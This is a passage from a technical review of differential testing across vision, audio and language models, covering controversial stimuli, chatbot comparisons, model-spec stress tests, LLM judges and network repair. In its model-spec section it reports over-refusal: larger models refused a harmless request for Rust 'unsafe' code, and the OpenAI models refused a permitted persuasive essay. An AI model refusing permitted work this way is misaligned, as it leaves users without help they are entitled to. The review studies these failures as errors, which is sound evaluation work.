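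Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only in a small region around each real photograph. It does not directly constrain the boundary between two classes further from the photographs, which is where the search found most of its disagreements. They suggest trying generative classifiers, which did well in the 2020 experiments, but nobody has tested those in this way on ImageNet-sized problems.

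### A success for robust networks in hearing

Adversarial training can still bring a network closer to people than standard training does. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the adversarially trained networks' correlation with human judgments on controversial images was about twice that of VGG-16 and Wide-ResNet. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) found a larger difference between the two kinds of training for hearing.

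They used two versions of a speech-recognition network, one standard and one adversarially trained, to predict activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. On natural sounds, the two versions predicted the activity about equally well. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025), an earlier report of the work, explains that the two versions' predictions were nearly identical, so brain recordings for these sounds could not have shown which version was better.

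The researchers therefore synthesized sounds for which the two networks' predictions were as close to uncorrelated as possible at every measured point of the cortex. They also made the predicted activity vary strongly from sound to sound, so that the differences would exceed the noise of a brain scanner. In six new participants, the robust network predicted responses to these sounds as well as, or slightly better than, responses to natural sounds, while the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero.

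This result is consistent with the one for robust image classifiers, because a robust network can be much better than its standard version and still differ a great deal from people. Skrill and colleagues compared a robust network with a standard one, whereas Reznik and colleagues compared robust networks with each other and with people.

### Are synthetic images a fair test?

These classifiers were not trained on optimized noise, so one could object that their outputs on it show nothing about how well they perform their intended task.

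Golan and colleagues reply that ordinary images cannot show what a network has learned. Suppose most photographs of pets come from phones and most photographs of wild animals from professional cameras. A network could tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture, and score well on every test drawn from the same collection. Only unusual images would reveal that it had not learned to recognize animals. Synthetic images test whether a network generalizes as people do. Golan and colleagues recommend using them alongside natural images, which they still consider necessary.

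Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte's 2026 review, *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*, covers both building and selecting controversial stimuli and connects them to Bayesian experimental design, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026). In Bayesian experimental design, researchers choose the experiment they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. For example, two models might start out equally likely to be right. If the first predicts that 90% of people will see a 7 in an image and the second predicts 10%, one person answering "7" raises the probability of the first model from 50% to 90%. If the predictions are 90% and 80%, the same answer raises it only to 53%.

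This calculation assumes that one of the models is right. In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an interview published by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Kriegeskorte said that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong." He still considers the comparisons useful because some models are clearly less wrong than others.

The reply is convincing for scientists who want to know whether a network recognizes objects the way people do, since a good model of human vision should also predict what people see in strange images. It is less convincing for a tester choosing a network for a known job. ABS best matched people's judgments of controversial digits, but it misclassifies 1% of ordinary ones, about four times as many as the capsule network. A post office that receives only ordinary handwriting should choose the capsule network.

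## Inputs that divide language models

Differential testing is harder with text than with images. Words are discrete, so a search cannot adjust a sentence gradually as it can adjust a pixel. Two models can also answer an open question in different words without either being wrong.

### Searching over words

A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. A tester can compute a gradient for these numbers, but a step along it usually ends at numbers that match no token. Suppose "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1). A step from "cat" might end at (0.8, 0.3), which matches neither. The input must be text, so the search has to jump to another token, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

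Text also can't be changed invisibly, as most adversarial examples require, because readers notice every altered word. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, point out that even rules such as allowing only synonym replacements often fail to preserve meaning. A search for inputs that make models disagree does not need to preserve meaning.

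### Sentence pairs that two models rank oppositely

Golan and colleagues compared nine models that estimate how likely a sentence is. The two simplest, called 2-gram and 3-gram, count how often two or three words occur in a row. Two more, an RNN and an LSTM, are neural networks that read one word at a time. The other five (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2) are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

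One hundred native English speakers saw pairs of eight-word sentences. For each pair, they chose the sentence they would be more likely to encounter and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each pair.

On 90 random pairs of sentences from Reddit, any two models agreed on the ranking 84.5% of the time on average. The 900 human judgements showed no significant difference between the models, and even the 2-gram model was not significantly below the noise ceiling.

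The researchers then selected pairs that would divide the models. Each model ranked 231,725 Reddit sentences from 0 (least likely) to 1 (most likely). If *r*ᴬ(*s*) is model A's rank for sentence *s*, the program looked for sentences *s*₁ and *s*₂ that

minimize *r*ᴬ(*s*₁) + *r*ᴮ(*s*₂), subject to *r*ᴮ(*s*₁) ≥ 0.5 and *r*ᴬ(*s*₂) ≥ 0.5.

A thus ranks *s*₁ very low and *s*₂ in its upper half, and B does the reverse. After the program discarded sentences that could not divide any two models, 85,749 remained, which can form about 3.7 billion sentence pairs. Integer programming, a method for optimizing many yes-or-no choices at once, picked ten sentence pairs for each of the 36 pairs of models.

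The researchers also built new sentences, using a version of maximum differentiation. Starting from a natural sentence *n*, the program solved

minimize log *p*ᴬ(*s*) subject to log *p*ᴮ(*s*) ≥ log *p*ᴮ(*n*).

The search tried to replace one of the eight words at a time. From a vocabulary of 29,157 words, it chose the replacement that most lowered the probability A assigned to the sentence, provided B still rated the sentence at least as likely as the original, *n*. It stopped after eight failed attempts in a row, then started again from *n* with the models' roles swapped. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", one search produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which GPT-2 rated much less likely than the original and ELECTRA rated at least as likely. The search with the roles swapped produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

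On the selected Reddit pairs, GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's choices best, and every model except those two and ELECTRA scored significantly below the noise ceiling. When people chose between two constructed sentences, every model except GPT-2 scored significantly below the noise ceiling. The RNN and the two counting models scored far below 50%, so people usually chose the sentence these models had ranked lower.

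All nine models date from 2020 or earlier, so their ranking is now of historical interest. The comparison with random pairs is still useful because it shows that ordinary sentences could not distinguish a table of word counts from a large transformer.

GPT-2 also made clear mistakes. It assigned a log probability of −32.26 to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" and −50.72 to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". If these are natural logarithms, the first probability is about 100 million times the second, but all ten people chose the second sentence. Some of them may not have known that Vernon Roche is a character in a video game.

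When people chose between a natural sentence and one built from it, every model predicted fewer than half of their choices on the pairs where the search had kept that model's probability from falling. In the pairs that used the 2-gram model to mislead GPT-2, people preferred the built sentence in only 22 of 100 judgements. All ten people preferred "I always cover for him and make excuses" to "We either wish for it or ourselves do", although GPT-2 gave the second a slightly higher log probability (−36.15, against −36.46).

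Scores below 50% make these failures look worse than they are, since GPT-2 assigned the two sentences about the same probability. It should still have assigned the broken one a far lower probability. The example shows that a weak model can expose errors in a much stronger one if people judge the result.

The method can also compare two ways of scoring sentences with the same network. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA use the words on both sides of a gap, so there is no single obvious way to compute a sentence's probability. A popular shortcut adds up the log probability of each token given all the others. Golan and colleagues instead filled in the words in 100 random orders and averaged the results.

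The shortcut was at least as accurate as the averages on random natural pairs. But on 120 pairs built to make the two methods disagree, 30 people's choices clearly favoured the averages for all three networks. The shortcut gave a high score to "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub", because the pieces of a long word predict one another well even if the sentence is nonsense. Both methods used the same network, so the fault had to lie in the scoring method. The comparison of nine models cannot identify causes the same way, because the models differed in both design and training data.

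The selected Reddit pairs were also harder for people. At least nine of ten people agreed on only 36.6% of them, compared with 52.2% of the random pairs and 60% of the pairs of constructed sentences.

### A competition between chatbots

A chatbot writes an answer instead of ranking sentences, so a tester needs to measure how much two answers differ. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared the embeddings of whole answers. They tested eight chatbots on science, mathematics, writing and programming. For each subject, they used three of the eight to help expand 3,000 existing questions into 30,000 new instructions.

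For each pair of chatbots, the program chose the instruction *x* that minimized

*M*(answer of A, answer of B) + λ · *M*(*x*, instructions already chosen),

where *M* measures similarity. The first term favours answers that differ, and the second favours instructions unlike those already chosen. Without the second term, four of the ten writing tasks selected were about poetry.

Ten instructions for each of the 28 pairs of chatbots gave 280 comparisons per subject. Thirteen graduate students saw both answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. Feng and colleagues turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system from chess, which updates A's rating *R*ᴬ after each comparison:

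new *R*ᴬ = *R*ᴬ + 4 · (*w* − 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400))).

Here *w* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between equally rated chatbots, a win raises the winner's rating by 2 points. If A is 400 points ahead, a win raises its rating by only 0.36 points and a loss lowers it by 3.64. The order of the comparisons affects the result, so the researchers averaged the ratings over 1,000 random resamples.

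GPT-4-Turbo came first and Vicuna-13B last, though newer models have long since replaced all eight. To test the selection method, Feng and colleagues compared it with random sampling on mathematics, using seven of the chatbots and ten instructions per pair. They treated accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the correct ranking:

| Chatbot | GSM8K accuracy | Rank with selected instructions | Rank with random instructions |
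|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 92.7% | 1 | 1 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 77.3% | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74.9% | 3 | 2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 72.3% | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 60.1% | 5 | 4 |
| WizardLM-13B | 13.5% | 7 | 6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.3% | 6 | 7 |

The rank correlation with GSM8K is 0.96 for selected instructions and 0.79 for random ones. The gap comes mostly from OpenChat-3.5, and the test appears to use only one random sample. The Elo ratings are stronger evidence. They spread over 355 points with selected instructions and 81 with random ones, which suggests that selection produced more one-sided results. The experiment held the number of judgements fixed, so it does not show how many fewer judgements selection needs. Measuring that would require adding random comparisons until their ranking was equally good.

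The similarity measure is also a weak point. Two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ only in the final number may have nearly identical embeddings, although at least one is wrong, while two good short stories may have very different ones. Feng and colleagues found that most of the selected writing tasks were open-ended, and that people tended to prefer longer answers to them. GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged 455 words and ChatGLM3-6B's averaged 221.

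### Prompts that expose differences between newer models

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent search, which generates difficult requests and keeps those that divide the models. The team started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "business optimization", and had language models write over 410,000 requests that set two values against each other, for example by asking for a one-sided sales pitch with no caveats.

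Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each value. A request's disagreement score is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve answers. If six answers score 5 and six score 1, the standard deviation is 2. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A single dissenter can reach that threshold only by scoring 0 when all the others score 6, or the reverse, so most requests above it split the models into groups. The researchers looked for lone outliers separately.

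To see how often a disagreement involved an error, they checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Three language models acted as judges, and the majority decided. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests of each kind, where "flagged" means that the judges called an answer non-compliant or ambiguous:

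| Requests | No answer flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Disagreement was thus a good sign that the judges would object to at least one answer, but they accepted all five in nearly a fifth of the most relevant cases. In one such case, all five models refused to explain how to build a weapon for self-defence, but only some suggested safer alternatives. Zhang and colleagues also found clear errors, such as larger models refusing a harmless request for code that uses Rust's "unsafe" feature.

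When the judges flagged all five answers, the cause was often a problem in the specification. For example, models are supposed to assume good intentions and also to avoid risky information, and some requests make it hard to do both. Some failures that the models shared could not be found by looking for disagreement. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present any point of view when asked.

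*Doc2CI* (2026) found a much lower share of errors in a more technical task, writing configuration files for services that automatically build and test software. It examined 86 descriptions for which one model's file closely matched a reference answer and another's did not. In 18 cases (21%), a low-scoring file was broken. In 51 (59%), the reference was only a fragment, and the low-scoring models had written a complete and often valid file around it.

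Most other recent tools look for patterns of behaviour rather than errors. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two models answer 1,000 real user prompts. A language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the program groups the descriptions into general hypotheses, which the researchers evaluate on 500 other prompts. *PromptSplit* identifies the categories of prompts on which two models differ. In Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an AI agent writes its own prompts and checks the differences it finds, because a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences.

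Tjuatja and Neubig, in *BehaviorBox*, look for kinds of text that one model generates more easily than another, such as "were" in "if you were". Existing text provides the correct answer, so nobody has to judge a reply. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares copies of one model that run at different numerical precisions, so the cause of any difference is known, as it is with two scoring methods for one network.

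So far, few studies have reported how many of the differences between separately trained models are errors. The 82% and 21% figures also measure different things, so a tester cannot use either as a general rate.

*What's the Difference?* (2025) notes that a single model usually gives different outputs to the same prompt. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of runs. Two runs will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, so two models that disagree at that rate may not differ at all. A tester should therefore run each model several times and compare the disagreement between models with the disagreement within each.

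### Judging open answers

**Checkable answers** are the most reliable where they exist, because a tester can run a program or compare a final number regardless of wording. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software migration in which the first wrong translation that had gone unnoticed was found because a second, cheaper model disagreed on one part of the program. The paper recommends using verified results to settle such disagreements, since both versions may be valid. However, reference answers can be too narrow, as they often were in *Doc2CI*.

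Human raters can judge almost anything, but their preferences and gaps in knowledge affect their judgments. They may prefer longer answers because those answers are more useful or only because they look more thorough. Asking raters to check specific facts before choosing would help distinguish between these reasons.

**Language models** are cheap enough to judge thousands of answers, and they sometimes agree well with people. Luo and colleagues tried two judges besides Claude Sonnet 4 on their disputed responses, and these agreed with the human majority almost as often as Claude did (92.5% and 93% of the time). The three judges agreed with one another slightly more often than with people, 94.5% to 96% of the time.

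Zhang and colleagues' judges were much less consistent about the Model Spec. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers while o3 flagged 35.5%. The judge o3 was also one of the five models under test. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), five judges applied the same written definition of prejudice to 301 texts. The share they called prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, so the choice of judge could change an error rate sixfold.

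Agreement between judges is not strong evidence either, because judges can also make the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 model setups with human readers. On the paper's scale, typical agreement was 0.040 between two readers, 0.093 between two models, and 0.178 between two models from 2026. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did.

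A second model can also check an answer without writing one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how surprising model B finds model A's answer, using perplexity:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability B gives to the answer's *i*th token. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. On three sets of questions with known answers, this signal predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. It still misses a mistake that both models find natural, and unusual wording could make a correct answer look suspicious.

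Like any other reference model, a language model used as a judge should not be one of the models under test, and the tester should check it on a labelled sample. The sample also shows whether the judge's mistakes favour one of the models under test.

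## Using the inputs to repair, audit and choose networks

A tester who finds inputs that a network gets wrong can add them to its training data, look for bad labels in the data it was already trained on, or use a different network for inputs of that kind. These fixes are indirect because a network has no faulty line of code to edit.

### Retraining on voted labels

Pei and colleagues trained LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 on the 60,000 MNIST training images, then added 100 of DeepXplore's inputs, labeled by the networks' majority vote, and trained for five more epochs. As controls, they retrained with 100 randomly selected images instead, and with 100 adversarial examples. Accuracy rose by 1% to 3% more with DeepXplore's inputs than with either control.

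All the versions had the same extra training, so extra training alone cannot explain the difference. But an advantage of 3 percentage points is hard to explain, because the three networks already classify 98.33% to 98.96% of the standard test images correctly, and none could gain more than 1.67 points there. Either the controls had made a network worse, the networks started out less accurate than these figures, or the researchers measured accuracy on other images. It is unclear from their description which of these happened.

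A wrong vote does the most harm to the network that was right. Suppose an image shows a 4. Networks A and B each give "9" a probability of 0.8, while C answers "4" and gives "9" only 0.05. The vote labels the image "9". With the usual training objective, training raises a network's score for the label in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that label. This value is 0.2 for A and B, and 0.95 for C. If the retraining works, all three networks will answer "9", and a later search will find no disagreement on this image because C has learned the others' mistake.

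Pei and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 voted labels were wrong. A person could label 100 digits in a few minutes, so voting saves little work in an experiment of this size.

### Measuring a repair on other data

*RobOT*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), tested whether retraining makes networks more robust. The researchers retrained classifiers of digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs on inputs from several tools. They measured accuracy on 20,000 adversarial examples per dataset, made by two standard attack programs. The average improvement was 48% with DeepXplore's inputs, 31% with DLFuzz's and 53% with ADAPT's.

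Retraining on adversarial examples often worked even better on the three simpler datasets, but the same two attack programs generated both the training examples and the test inputs. Networks retrained this way had limited protection against DeepXplore's inputs, classifying 80% of its digits correctly but only 19% of its CIFAR-10 photographs.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* had already warned that retraining on generated tests does not necessarily improve robustness. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes a sensible precaution, in which developers use samples from users or an unrelated tool to compare the network before and after retraining.

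This separation is easy to break by accident. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) altered test images with effects such as fog and blur, kept those that a single network misclassified, and retrained the network on some of them. Average accuracy on altered images held back from training rose from 2.8% to 80.4%. The starting figure was low because the tool keeps only inputs that cause errors. Accuracy on the original test images barely changed on average, though it rose by more than 3 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph. Some of that rise may have come from retraining on altered copies of those same test images.

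The choice of seeds strongly affected accuracy after retraining. The selection method from a tool called TensorFuzz found errors from only 7% of the available seeds. Retraining on those errors cut accuracy on the original images by 21 points on average, and by 43 points on CIFAR-100. With a method that found errors from 78% of the seeds, accuracy hardly changed. A tester should therefore retrain on a few inputs from each of many seeds, even if one seed yields hundreds.

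*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) checked a repair more thoroughly. The researchers used DFlare to find inputs on which a compressed network and its original disagree. They then trained a small extra network to correct the compressed network's answers, rather than retraining the compressed network itself. Because they used the original's answers as labels, the repair aimed to match the original even on inputs that the original gets wrong.

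On inputs held back from training, the extra network removed an average of 32.7% of the disagreements. It also created new disagreements on an average of 4.2% of the seeds, where the two networks had agreed. This rate ranged from almost zero on digits to 12.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The test used equal numbers of seeds and inputs that caused disagreements, which makes the repair look better than it would in use. If the networks disagreed on 100 of 10,000 ordinary images and the average rates applied, the repair would remove about 33 disagreements and create more than 400.

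The researchers then ran DFlare again on six of the repaired networks. It still found a disagreement from every seed, but finding each one took 2.3 to 5.9 times as long.

### Finding mislabelled training images

Pei and colleagues also used disagreements to look for bad training labels. They trained one LeNet-5 on MNIST and another on a copy with 30% of the nines relabelled as ones. DeepXplore generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. The researchers then searched the training set for the images most similar to these, by structural similarity, and flagged them as mislabelled. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

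The paper does not report how many correctly labelled images were flagged by mistake, and without that number the result is hard to judge. MNIST's training set has about 6,700 ones and 5,900 nines, and about 1,800 of the nines were mislabelled as ones. Flagging every image labelled 1 would catch all of them, but about four in five of the flagged images would be correctly labelled.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers knew which network had been trained on bad data and which two digits to look for. They also had a clean copy of the dataset, so they could have found every changed label by comparing the two versions. The method would be more useful to a tester who can get a network trained on trustworthy data but not the data itself. It would probably fail if both networks had been trained on the same bad labels.

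When the method works, it gives better evidence about which network is wrong than a vote does. Another network's vote only adds one more prediction for the disputed image. If the most similar training images are plainly nines labeled 1, a person can see which network is wrong and why.

### Learning which network to use

If two networks fail on different kinds of image, a third program can learn which network to use for each image. *DiffGAN* describes such a selector for four pairs of digit classifiers. For each pair, the researchers started with 1,200 labelled images from DiffGAN's search and 1,200 from DRfuzz's, then discarded the invalid ones and those that both networks got wrong. The training label for each remaining image was the network that had classified it correctly.

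The selector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used image features computed by VGG-16. For each pair of networks, the researchers trained one selector on 700 of DiffGAN's images and another on 700 of DRfuzz's, then tested both on 200 other disputed images, half from each tool. The selectors trained on DiffGAN's images chose the right network 79% to 87% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for those trained on DRfuzz's.

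The experiment has no control that always uses the better network of the pair. The researchers' counts of which network was right suggest that it would have been correct on about 66% to 74% of such images. For the first pair, it would have been correct on about 74%, compared with 78% for the selector trained on DRfuzz's images and 87% for the one trained on DiffGAN's. The selector therefore probably learned something useful from DiffGAN's images, but may have learned little from DRfuzz's.

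The gain on ordinary images would be small, because the first pair disagrees on only 82 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Even if the selector did as well on those, going from 74% to 87% would correct at most about 11 more images, or 0.1% of the test set. The system would also have to run VGG-16, a large network, on every image. A selector makes more sense when the networks disagree often or the inputs in use resemble the disputed ones.

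### Fine-tuning on images selected by maximum differentiation

Maximum differentiation produces images that people have judged, so the images can also serve as training data. Wang and Ma (2020), in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, tried this with a model that scores a distorted picture without seeing the undistorted original. The nine models it competed against, including SSIM, have an easier task because they compare the picture with the original.

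Wang and Ma selected pairs from 100,000 distorted images as in the group competition, with the model first as defender and then as attacker. Fifteen people rated the selected images. Wang and Ma then trained the model further on a mixture of these images and its old training data, and repeated the whole process once.

They tested each version of the model on a new set of selected images. The rank correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.63 at the start, 0.82 after the first round and 0.81 after the second. All nine competing models did worse on the second set than on the first, so easier images probably don't explain the improvement. The original model had scored severely darkened photographs too highly. After the first round, its score for one such photograph, which it had not been trained on, fell from 57 to 36 out of 100.

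On standard test sets, most of the gain came from extra training. Wang and Ma continued training another copy on the old data alone. On KADID-10k, the largest of four sets, the correlation was 0.861 before the extra training, 0.870 after two rounds with only the old data and 0.872 with the selected images added. The selected images may have helped more on photographs with real camera faults, where the correlation rose from 0.403 to 0.533 in one collection, but Wang and Ma report no control for that test. They also saw signs of overfitting in the second round and took them as a reason to stop.

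The stronger rivals need an undistorted original, which photographs with real camera faults don't have. In *Troubleshooting Blind Image Quality Models in the Wild*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) made rivals from the model itself. They pruned it in 18 ways, removing different weights or filters, and averaged random groups of eight pruned copies to get 120 rivals. Pruning tends to damage a network's answers most on images it has learned poorly, so disagreements with the pruned copies can reveal those images. The copies probably share many of the model's errors, which this method would miss.

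In each of two rounds, the researchers collected about 1,200 pairs, had 20 people rate them, and retrained the model and its pruned copies. They then compared the original model with both retrained versions on new images, again using human ratings. Aggressiveness, which measures how well a model exposes other models' errors, rose from −2.83 to 1.37 after the first round and 1.47 after the second. The model's resistance to having its own errors exposed also improved, mostly in the first round.

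The experiment did not include a model retrained on the same number of randomly chosen, human-rated images, so it remains open whether training on the selected images helps more than training on random ones. Selection does clearly find images that the model scores badly. In a separate test, the original model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.14 with human ratings on 200 images selected by maximum differentiation, compared with 0.73 on 200 random ones.

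### From a disagreement to a checked repair

On a very small task, a repair can be checked on every input. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studied networks whose calculations can be converted into readable Python code. One network had to count how often each symbol appears in a list. It was right on every sampled test, but for a list of seven 4s it answered 6. The code showed that the network had counted seven correctly but had no output label for 7, because no training example had needed one.

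The researchers added examples with counts of six and seven and trained five new networks. All five were right on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven symbols drawn from a set of six.

Nobody can test every possible photograph, and the cause of an error is seldom so easy to find. For ordinary networks, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Ask people to label the disputed inputs, and discard the invalid ones.
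2. Group the confirmed errors and look at the most similar training images. Correct any wrong labels, and collect more examples of kinds of input that are rare in the training data.
3. Divide the confirmed errors into a training part and a test part by seed, so that altered copies of one image never appear in both.
4. Retrain the network on the training part, using the human labels and mixing in the original data. Train a control copy for just as long with the same number of randomly chosen, labelled inputs.
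5. Compare the original network, the repaired one and the control on ordinary test images and on the test part.
6. Search again from new seeds, comparing the repaired network with networks that took no part in the first search or the retraining. Ask people to label a random sample of the new disagreements, and count how often the repaired network is wrong.
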